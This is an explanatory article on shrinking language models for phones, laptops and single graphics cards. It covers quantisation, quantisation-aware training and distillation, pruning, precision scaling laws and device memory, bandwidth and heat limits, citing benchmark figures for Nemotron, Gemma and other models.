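Storing LLaMA 2-13B's KV cache for 8,192 tokens in 4 bits would shrink it from 6.7 gigabytes to about 1.7 gigabytes, plus the scales. *SAW-INT4* (2026) rotates keys before storing them in 4 bits and rotates each query (the numbers that attention compares with the keys) in the same way. Rotating both leaves their product unchanged, so the model attends to the same tokens as before, apart from the effects of rounding. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a product of 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Rotation turns them into (3, −1) and (4,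 2), each divided by √2, and their product is (12 − 2) ÷ 2 = 5.

### Quantisation-aware training

When post-training methods lose too much accuracy, developers can train the model further while simulating the low precision. Rounding makes this difficult because it produces gradients of zero. Changing a weight from 1.40 to 1.41, for example, doesn't change the loss because both values round to 1.

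The straight-through estimator avoids this by ignoring the rounding when it calculates gradients. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, write it as a replacement for each weight w:

w + SG(Q(w) − w)

Q(w) is the rounded weight, and SG (stop-gradient) makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates gradients. In the forward pass the two w's cancel, so the model uses Q(w). In the backward pass only the first w is treated as a variable, so the gradient reaches the unrounded weight as if there had been no rounding.

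Suppose the weight is 1.4, the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. The weight rounds to 1, so the output is 1 and the squared error is 1. The gradient of that error with respect to the rounded weight is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, and the estimator applies it to the unrounded 1.4. The gradient is not strictly correct for the unrounded weight, but it moves the weight in the right direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2 and reduces the error to zero.

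Quantisation-aware training takes more computation per step than ordinary training, because the gradients stay in high precision and simulating the rounding adds work. It therefore doesn't save training time, as training in FP8 or NVFP4 does. The benefit comes later, when the model runs with weights stored in fewer bits.

Google trained its Gemma 3 models this way for about 5,000 steps. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that this reduced the increase in perplexity from 4-bit quantisation by 54%, while the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model shrank from 54 gigabytes to 14.1. For Gemma 4, Google estimates that the 31-billion-parameter model needs 69.9 gigabytes in 16 bits and 17.5 in 4 bits, including 20% overhead. The 4-bit estimate is probably a little low, because it is a quarter of the 16-bit one, and the Gemma documentation's *Quantization Aware Training (QAT)* gives 4.5 bits per weight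 for the 4-bit format once the scales are included.

Google also made a format for phones. It uses 2 bits for some layers, fixes the activation scales during training and compresses the vocabulary tables and the KV cache. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, this format reduces E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, to about 1 gigabyte. E2B needs 11.4 gigabytes in 16 bits and 2.9 in the ordinary 4-bit format.

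### Training towards the original model's answers

Ordinary quantisation-aware training teaches the model to predict the next token of its training texts. That can undo what the model learned in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Xin and colleagues at Nvidia instead trained the quantised model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, a method they call quantisation-aware distillation.

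They compared ordinary training with distillation on a model called Llama Nemotron Super V1. Ordinary training brought the NVFP4 model's loss on held-out texts to 0.408, the same as the original's. Yet the two models' probabilities differed considerably, with a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, of 0.311. Distillation left a slightly higher loss of 0.416 but a divergence of only 0.004. An identical loss therefore does not show that the compressed model behaves like the original.

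The difference showed up in hard tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions. Scores are percentages, and all the quantised versions use NVFP4.

| Model and test | BF16 original | Post-training quantisation | Quantisation-aware training | Quantisation-aware distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B), AIME | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
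| Nemotron Nano V2 (9B), AIME | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B), AIME | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B), GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |

On three of the four models, ordinary quantisation-aware training did worse than no retraining. The extra training damaged the skills that AceReason and Nemotron 3 Nano had gained from extensive reinforcement learning. Google's Gemma 3 recipe avoids the problem because it also uses the original model's probabilities as its target.

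The distilled scores may be slightly inflated, because Xin and colleagues took the ten versions with the lowest validation loss from each training run and reported the one with the best average on the tests themselves. The largest model lost the most from post-training quantisation, but Nvidia quantised all of its matrix multiplications, while leaving the attention layers and some others in BF16 in the 9- and 30-billion-parameter models. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to quantisation.

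Distillation needed between 0.3 billion and 6 billion tokens, compared with trillions for a full training run. AceReason recovered its mathematics score even when distilled only on programming problems, reaching 62.0% on AIME, the same as with both mathematics and programming data.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them. The simplest rule is to drop the smallest ones. This example removes half of eight weights, first without restrictions and then in the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four:

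| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unstructured | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2:4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Unstructured pruning keeps the largest weights wherever they are, so it usually reduces accuracy the least. But a tensor core multiplies whole blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros at irregular positions, so although the model takes up less storage, it may run no faster.

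The 2:4 pattern requires keeping the 0.2 and dropping the −0.5, which is larger in magnitude. In return, tensor cores that support the pattern can skip half the multiplications, which at best doubles their speed. Each remaining weight needs 2 bits to record its position, so a group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of 44%. A group of four 4-bit weights takes 12 bits instead of 16, a saving of only 25%, because the positions still take 4 bits.

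Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns, attention heads or layers. This leaves an ordinary model with smaller matrices, so it uses less memory and runs faster on any chip. It is also the least selective method, because a row contains useful weights as well as useless ones. Developers therefore rank the parts by importance before pruning, for example by removing one layer at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. They then retrain the pruned model to recover its accuracy.

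In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia pruned a model from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion. The smaller model ran 1.2 times as fast with accuracy on par with the original, and needed about 1/300 as many training tokens as a new model of that size would have. Nvidia chose the size to fit a graphics card with 32 gibibytes of memory. In FP4, the original's weights took 29.5 gibibytes, which left 2.5 for the KV cache and activations. At the same memory per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take about 25 gibibytes.

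### Teaching a smaller model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. An ordinary training text contains just one continuation of "The cat sat on the", such as "mat". A teacher might give "mat" a probability of 70%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%. These figures also tell the student that "floor" and "sofa" are reasonable and that thousands of other words are not. The usual loss is the KL divergence:

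Σ p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

If the teacher's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% and the student's are 40%, 30% and 30%, the loss is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20. The loss falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. Developers who can't see a teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher has generated, which carries less information per token.

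Quantisation approximates the weights of a finished model, so the result has the same number of parameters and, at best, roughly the same abilities in less space. Distillation uses a teacher model to train a student, which gives the student different weights from those it would have learned from ordinary texts. A student with 4 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 8 gigabytes however good its teacher was, but a better teacher can make it more capable. Distillation can therefore raise the ability of models that fit on a given device, while quantisation can make an existing model small enough to fit. In quantisation-aware distillation, the student is a lower-precision version of the teacher, and the training only has to recover the abilities lost to rounding.

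The student has fewer parameters than its teacher, so it usually can't match the teacher on everything. Developers often create the student by pruning the teacher, so that it starts training with weights the teacher has already learned instead of random ones.

### From 24 gigabytes to 2.9

Nvidia combined all these methods in its Nemotron Nano family. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, then pruned and distilled it to 9 billion parameters. In *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026), Nvidia used the 9-billion-parameter model as the teacher for a 4-billion-parameter student.

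A small network called a router, trained alongside the student, selected what to remove. It cut the model from 56 layers to 42, the width of each token's row from 4,480 numbers to 3,136, and the inner width of the feed-forward layers from 15,680 to 12,544. Each remaining feed-forward matrix therefore had 70% of its original size in one dimension and 80% in the other, or 56% of its weights. Because only 17 of the 25 feed-forward layers were kept, that part of the model ended up with 38% of its original weights.

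The student then trained on 213 billion tokens to match the teacher. By the rules of thumb for counting FLOP, this took about 9 × 10²¹, including the teacher's forward passes. Training a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take about 50 times as much compute. After distillation, Nvidia applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then quantised the model.

| Version | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
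|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 9 billion | 16 | 18 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.97 billion | 16 | 7.9 GB |
| The same in 8-bit integers | 3.97 billion | about 8 | 4.13 GB |
| The same in mixed precision | 3.97 billion | about 5.8 | 2.9 GB |

The first three sizes follow from the parameter counts. The 8-bit file is a conversion by litert-community, a group that adapts models for Google's on-device software. The smallest file is the download in Ollama's *Nemotron-3-Nano*, which may differ from the 4-bit file that Nvidia released. Pruning shrank the model by a factor of three and lower precision by a further factor of 2.7, for a total factor of eight.

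Nvidia says that both its FP8 and its 4-bit versions reached 100% of the BF16 model's accuracy at the median of its tests. A median can hide losses on individual tests, and the scores that Nvidia published are more mixed:

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 43.2 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.0 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Orak (playing video games) | 22.9 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
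| HaluEval (avoiding false statements) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| RULER (long texts) | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |

The 4-bit version lost 14% of its score in video games and gained 9% on IFBench, which tests instruction following. Rounding is unlikely to make a model better at following instructions, so some of these differences are probably noise. The results for tool use are more worrying. When Nvidia let the model reason before answering, the FP8 version scored lower than the original on all three Tau2 tests of customer service with tools, falling from 33.3% to 25.3% on the airline test. With reasoning off, it scored higher than the original on one of the three.

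The model ran up to 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on two of Nvidia's small computers. The 4-bit version reached 18 tokens per second on the Jetson Orin Nano, a robotics board with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was up to twice the speed of the 9-billion-parameter model. On the larger AGX Orin board, Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron3 Nano 4B* lists 26.3 tokens per second for the 4-bit version and 19.9 for BF16 with one request at a time. With several requests at once, BF16 was faster, at 72.9 tokens per second against 40.9. The two versions ran on different software, which probably explains part of the difference. Weight-only quantisation also helps least when many requests share each reading of the weights.

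## How far precision can fall before quality suffers

Some 4-bit models score almost the same as their 16-bit originals, while others lose nearly a third of their points on hard mathematics. Several research groups have looked for formulas that use a model's size, training data and bit width to predict how much quality it will lose. Most find that the loss is small at 8 bits. They disagree about lower precisions, and their estimates of the best precision range from about 7 bits down to 1.

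### Treating lost precision as lost parameters

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss. The standard one is

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows, while E remains however large both become.

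Kumar and colleagues added precision to this law. They trained 465 models of 30 to 220 million parameters at 3 to 16 bits, then checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. Training with P-bit weights gave about the same loss as training a smaller model at full precision:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ measures how sensitive the weights are, and each extra bit helps less than the one before. Activations and the KV cache have factors of the same form, and the three effects multiply:

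N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The fitted formula has a small offset in each exponent, which the published version omits for readability. With these offsets, a model keeps 70% of its effective parameters with 4-bit weights, 33% with 4-bit activations and 83% with a 4-bit cache. Multiplying these shows that a model trained with all three at 4 bits keeps only 19%, so it would need about five times as many parameters to make up the loss. With all three at 8 bits, it keeps 83%.

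Kumar and colleagues then assumed that training cost is proportional to bit width, so halving the bits allows twice the parameters at the same cost. Doubling the parameters at 8 bits gives 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 times the original number of effective parameters, while quadrupling them at 4 bits gives only 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 times. They found that the best precision was 7 to 8 bits for any training budget. If the developer has already fixed the model's size, the best precision rises slowly with the amount of training.

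### Why small, heavily trained models should suffer most

For models trained in 16 bits and quantised afterwards, the same experiments gave a second formula:

added loss = C × (D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

Each bit of precision removed multiplies the damage to model quality by 5.4. The damage grows with more training data and shrinks with more parameters, so it depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training stores more information in the weights, which makes any change to them more harmful. The pattern appeared with three quantisation methods, GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding.

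The table applies their fitted constants to a model with 1 billion parameters and 4-bit weights. It includes the offset in the exponent, without which the added loss would be about a third as large.

| Training tokens | Loss in 16 bits | Added by 4-bit weights | Loss in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3.050 | 0.028 | 3.078 |
| 100 billion | 2.973 | 0.064 | 3.037 |
| 1 trillion | 2.931 | 0.205 | 3.136 |

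Increasing the training data from 100 billion tokens to a trillion improves the 16-bit model but makes the 4-bit version worse. The 4-bit version starts getting worse at just under 100 billion tokens. With 8-bit weights, the added loss at a trillion tokens would be only 0.0002.

If the formula holds, small models for phones and laptops, where 4-bit weights are most needed, would also lose the most quality from them. Developers train small models on far more than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that make the best use of a training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Training in low precision from the start reduces the problem, since Kumar and colleagues found that models trained this way lose less quality when quantised further.

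However, the example is a long extrapolation, because the formula comes from models of at most 220 million parameters. Later work on larger models points to a different cause.

### Training length or learning rate

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) reports the effects of quantising hundreds of intermediate versions of openly documented models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. The damage from quantisation rose early in training and then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began lowering the learning rate near the end.

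Training runs usually end with a lowered learning rate, so the effect of lowering the rate is easy to confuse with the effect of a longer run. To separate them, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and lowered the rate at several points, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage from reduced precision was similar each time. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the amount of training data. With a constant rate and a short final decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

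One explanation is that a falling learning rate lets the model settle into a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss more. Developers can't just skip lowering the rate, because it also reduces the 16-bit loss. They can choose the higher of two learning rates that work equally well, or average the weights from several points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, averaging gave a better 3-bit model than any of the lowered rates did.

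Long training therefore doesn't necessarily make a small model quantise badly. Size may still matter, since the smallest Qwen3.5 model lost far more quality than the largest in Cook and colleagues' NVFP4 tests.

### From 8 bits to 4

The estimate of 7 to 8 bits for training also depended on the method. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-type models of 30 to 800 million parameters with low-precision weights and activations. They changed the usual method by applying a Hadamard rotation before rounding and ignoring the gradients of numbers with large rounding errors, where the straight-through estimator is least reliable. They fitted a separate multiplier for each bit width instead of assuming a curve.

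The table compares the two sets of results. The "equal memory" columns multiply each share by 16 ÷ P, because a P-bit model can fit 16 ÷ P times as many parameters as a 16-bit model in the same memory. The figures for Kumar and colleagues are calculated from their constants, with the offsets included.

| Bits | Share of parameters, Kumar | Equal memory, Kumar | Share of parameters, QuEST | Equal memory, QuEST |
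|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.43 | 2.29 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.32 |

With the better recipe, a 4-bit model keeps 70% of its effective parameters instead of 19%, and 4 bits becomes the best width. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each activation tensor, so their 4-bit result was probably close to a worst case. When Panferov and colleagues quantised only the weights, the best width fell to 2 bits.

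The 4-bit optimum depends on the assumptions that training data is practically unlimited and that speed rises in proportion to the bits saved. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, however, the 800-million-parameter model processed prompts only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in INT4 as in BF16, which uses four times as many bits.

### Do floating-point formats follow the same law?

Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integers, whereas most low-precision training uses floats. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes 366 training runs with floating-point formats. The Tencent team fitted a law to 358 of them and checked it on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The law leaves the parameter count alone and adds a penalty:

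added loss = (D^β ÷ N^α) × log₂(block size) ÷ [γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν]

The loss in quality from low precision grows with the amount of training data, so each format has a point beyond which more data makes the model worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the scaling law predicts that this point comes at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. The best precision rises with the compute budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits over a very wide range of budgets.

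The FP4 limit is uncertain in both directions. The Tencent team rounded to the nearest value, without the rotations and stochastic rounding that made Nvidia's long 4-bit runs possible, so current recipes may do better. But the team rounded only one input to each matrix multiplication, choosing the one that did the least harm. Faster multiplication requires rounding both, which would do more damage.

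*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for the two kinds of law, using a much simpler model that can be solved mathematically. Integer rounding produces errors of about the same size for large and small numbers, which hides weak signals and reduces the model's effective size. Floating-point errors are proportional to the number being rounded, so weak signals survive and the effective size stays the same. Both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data and add a fixed error.

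The distinction between integer and floating-point formats is less clear at 4 bits. FP4's values are evenly spaced from 0 to 2, so it behaves like an integer format in that range. Kumar and colleagues' formula also fitted their own floating-point runs well. In QuEST, INT4 did slightly better than FP4.

### One-bit and ternary weights

Precision can go even lower if only the weights need to be stored compactly. Maskey and colleagues trained three models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of weights, on 150 billion tokens each. For the two low-precision models, they used quantisation-aware training and chose the permitted values by clustering the weights instead of spacing them evenly. Block scales add a quarter of a bit per weight.

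| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the move to 4 bits. The 1-bit model is better than the 4-bit one at programming but worse at mathematics, and it is 23% slower. It also needed about 2.6 times as much training computation, because it has more parameters in the same amount of memory.

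Maskey and colleagues' scaling law also favours the lowest precision, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula guarantees that result. They used 1 − e^(−P/γ) for weights alone and without an offset, and this expression divided by P always increases as P falls, whatever the value of γ. The test scores are better evidence, but they come from models trained on only 5 to 38 tokens per parameter. It is unclear whether 1-bit weights would still be the best choice if the models were trained for as long as a typical phone model.

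BitNet b1.58, a 2024 design, restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1. Three possible values carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, although software often stores each weight in 2 bits because that is faster to unpack. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting the activation, skipping it or adding it. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of this design with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists more recent ternary models, including DeepGrove's Maple, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters. Those parameters would take about 4 gigabytes at 1.58 bits each, compared with 40 at 16 bits.

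Maskey and colleagues criticise early work on 1-bit and ternary models for relying mainly on loss and the probabilities of given answers, rather than on generated text. Even by loss, the results are mixed. *pQuant* (2026) found that 1-bit and ternary BitNet models with 1.3 billion parameters still trailed a 16-bit model of the same size, and that adding some 8-bit parts nearly closed the gap. Comparing models with equal parameter counts puts BitNet at a disadvantage, because a ternary model takes only a tenth of the memory of a 16-bit one.

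A few parts of a network also seem to need more precision than the rest. In *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), training set the width of each group of 64 weights to 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits. About 69% of the groups ended up at 1 bit, while an early part of the network averaged about 2.5 bits.

### Extrapolating to large training runs

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage from low precision is permanent, whereas effective-parameter laws imply that a larger model can always make up for it. Suppose a weight's ideal value is 0.25 and the format stores only whole numbers. Rounding it to 0 gives the smallest error. But training keeps pushing the unrounded copy of the weight upwards until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back three times as hard. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, and its average squared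 error is three times that of a constant 0, however long training lasts.

Their law therefore adds two fixed error terms, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. It predicted the loss more accurately than an earlier law without these terms when tested on models and token counts left out of the fitting. As compute budgets grow, the other terms shrink but the fixed errors remain, so the best precision rises. On a chip where NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast, the best choice under the law is 8 bits in the forward pass above about 10²⁰ FLOP and in both passes above about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

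Kim and colleagues' largest run took only 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of thumb, so the second threshold is extrapolated to 250 times more computation than that run used. Nvidia trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, with over a hundred times more computation than the threshold. The estimated loss gap for Nemotron was low, which suggests that the permanent error can be small, but there is no full 8-bit run to compare it with.

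| Work | Largest model | Most training tokens | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 26 billion | 7–8 bits at any budget |
| Tencent | 70 billion (most under 0.7 billion) | 100 billion in the main runs | 4–8 bits, rising with budget |
| QuEST | 0.8 billion | 80 billion | 4 bits, or 2 for weights only |
| Maskey and colleagues | 31 billion (law fitted up to 3.9 billion) | 150 billion | 1 bit, weights only |
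| Kim and colleagues | 0.9 billion | 36 billion | 4 bits for small budgets, 8 for large |

Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times more than any run in the table. In all these experiments, each extra bit helps less than the last, and this is likely to hold at that scale. The optimal number of bits has changed with the rounding method and with which values are rounded, so none of these figures is a firm limit for large models.

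### What averages hide

Nearly all these laws predict average loss on ordinary text, which can stay almost the same while a particular ability declines. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that two models that take the same number of bits to store, such as an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, can differ significantly in reliability.

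The clearest evidence of damage is in multi-step reasoning. Llama Nemotron's AIME score dropped sharply after 4-bit quantisation, and Maskey and colleagues' 1-bit model fell furthest behind the 4-bit one in mathematics. Small errors can add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 61% of 50-step problems, but at 98% it completes only 36%. The damage varies a great deal, though, and the AIME score of the smaller Nemotron Nano V2 barely fell.

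A model's training also affects how well it withstands quantisation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage of its later training and found that the stage that taught general reasoning greatly increased the damage. Training on longer texts reduced it, as did the later stages that taught the model to follow instructions and match human preferences. These results cover damage to the model as a whole, so they don't show that its ability to handle long texts survives quantisation. The small Nemotron model's unchanged score on RULER is more direct evidence of that, but only for one model.

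Low precision may also impair instruction following. Maskey and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation which found that precision below about 8 bits substantially harmed models' ability to follow instructions, judge their own certainty and learn from examples in a prompt. But the 4-bit Nemotron model did better than the original on one instruction-following test and worse on another.

There is even less evidence about less common languages and refusals of harmful requests. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model had a higher multilingual average after training in NVFP4 than in FP8, but that average could hide losses in rarer languages. None of Maskey and colleagues' twelve tests covers refusals, so a 1-bit model that matches a 4-bit one on all of them could still differ in which harmful requests it refuses.

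## What limits a model on a phone, laptop or single graphics card

A compressed model that keeps its quality must still fit in the memory of the device that runs it. Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can respond to one user, and power and heat limit how long a phone or laptop can sustain that speed.

### The memory budget

A running model needs memory for three things:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

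Epoch AI used this calculation to estimate the largest model that fits on a single gaming graphics card. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit models once the scales are included. For a text of 8,000 tokens, it allowed 6.6 GiB of KV cache at 8 bits per number (a GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.07 gigabytes). It allowed another 2 GiB for overhead, such as the GPU's own software and memory lost in gaps between blocks of data.

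| | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory available | 22.4 GiB | 29.8 GiB |
| Left for weights with 8,000 tokens of text | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
| Largest model | 27 billion parameters | about 40 billion |
| Left for weights with 20,000 tokens of text | 5.4 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Largest model | 11 billion | 25 billion |

The rows for 20,000 tokens use Epoch AI's figure of 15 GiB for the longer cache. Reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens in an average answer, and Epoch AI found that their answers were growing fivefold per year. A card that can hold a 27-billion-parameter model for short conversations may therefore have to run a much smaller one for long reasoning.

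The loss is smaller in practice, because a smaller model usually has a smaller cache. LLaMA 2-13B with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache for 20,000 tokens would take about 16 GiB including overhead, which fits easily on the 24-gigabyte card. Epoch AI's cache is also large by recent standards, at roughly 870 kilobytes per token. LLaMA-3.1 405B, a far bigger model, would need 258 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. At 258 kilobytes per token, the 24-gigabyte card would have room for about 37 billion parameters with 8,000 tokens and 31 billion with 20,000.

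Stronger compression of the cache can extend the context much further. *One Million Tokens in 20GB* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model running on a Mac mini with 32 gigabytes of memory. It held 1,048,576 tokens of text in 19.5 GiB, including the weights, partly by storing the cached values in 2 bits each. It generated 9.5 tokens per second. The model found a hidden password every time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, only 3% of the full length.

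On a phone or a laptop without a separate graphics card, the model shares memory with the operating system and every open app, so it can use only part of the advertised capacity. A model on a separate graphics card can use most of the card's memory.

### The speed limit for one user

For a single user, the time needed to read the weights sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

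A dense model uses all its weights for every token. With 32 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, the weights take up 17.3 gigabytes. A laptop-class chip might read 546 gigabytes per second, the lowest bandwidth among the main chips that Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested in *Intelligence per Watt*. Because the chip must read all the weights to generate each token, it is limited to 546 ÷ 17.3, or about 32 tokens per second.

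| Memory bandwidth | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 135 GB/s (Snapdragon X Elite laptop chip) | 31 tokens per second | 8 |
| 546 GB/s | 126 | 32 |
| 1,792 GB/s (RTX PRO 6000 graphics card) | 415 | 104 |

Eight tokens per second is about as fast as people read, so it may be enough for a short reply, but it is far too slow for a model that reasons at length before answering. A 20,000-token answer would take 42 minutes at that speed, and more than 10 minutes even at 32 tokens per second.

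Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also reads the KV cache for every token. With Epoch AI's cache sizes, the limit for the 32-billion-parameter model on the 546 GB/s chip falls from 32 tokens per second to 22 when the text reaches 8,000 tokens, and to 16 at 20,000 tokens. Memory also delivers less than its rated bandwidth. In a copying test, the RTX PRO 6000 reached about 83% of its rating.

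Software can exceed the limit by producing more than one token each time it reads the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The gain depends on how many of those predictions the large model accepts.

### Mixture-of-experts models and offloading

Mixture-of-experts models suit devices with plenty of memory but modest bandwidth. Mixtral-8x7B, an early example, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion per token. On the 546 GB/s chip, it can generate at most 78 tokens per second, compared with 22 for a dense model of the same total size.

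The model's total size still determines whether it fits in memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that a 4-bit Mixtral fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights do fit, but they take 23.5 gigabytes and leave almost no room for the cache and overhead. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take 25.4 gigabytes, more than the card holds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs about 65 gigabytes at the same number of bytes per parameter, so it fits comfortably on an Apple M4 Max computer with 128 gigabytes of memory but not on any gaming card.

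When a model is too big for a graphics card, software can keep some of the weights in the computer's main memory or on its storage drive. This is called offloading, and it is slow because the weights in slower memory dominate the time per token. Suppose a dense model has 20 gigabytes of weights, and the card can read its own memory at 1,800 gigabytes per second but main memory at only 50:

| Weights on the card | Weights in main memory | Time per token | Tokens per second |
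|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | none | 11 ms | 90 |
| 18 GB | 2 GB | 10 + 40 = 50 ms | 20 |
| 10 GB | 10 GB | 6 + 200 = 206 ms | 5 |

Moving a tenth of the weights off the card makes the model four and a half times slower. Offloading works better for mixture-of-experts models, because each token needs only a few of the offloaded experts. If a model of the same size used a tenth of its weights per token, evenly spread over both memories, the time in the middle row would fall to about 5 milliseconds, or 200 tokens per second. Software can reduce the time further by storing on the card the weights that every token uses.

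In its estimates, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, without offloading. This puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, since they usually perform worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

### Power and heat

Reading weights takes energy as well as time. DDR memory uses about 160 picojoules per byte, as given earlier, so reading a 3-billion-parameter model in 4 bits takes 0.26 joules per token. This overstates the energy a phone uses to read the weights, because phone memory needs less energy per byte than DDR modules, but it leaves out the energy used by the arithmetic and the screen.

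A typical phone battery stores about 54,000 joules. At 0.26 joules per token, a 500-token answer would use about a quarter of a percent of the charge, so occasional short replies hardly drain the battery. An answer with long reasoning that runs to 20,000 tokens would use about 10%.

Heat can become a problem sooner. Generating 30 tokens per second at 0.26 joules each takes about 8 watts. A phone has no fan and can give off only a few watts for long without becoming uncomfortable to hold, so it slows its chip as the temperature rises. A short test can therefore show a higher speed than the phone can sustain. A laptop with a fan can run at higher power, and a desktop graphics card such as the RTX PRO 6000 can draw 600 watts.

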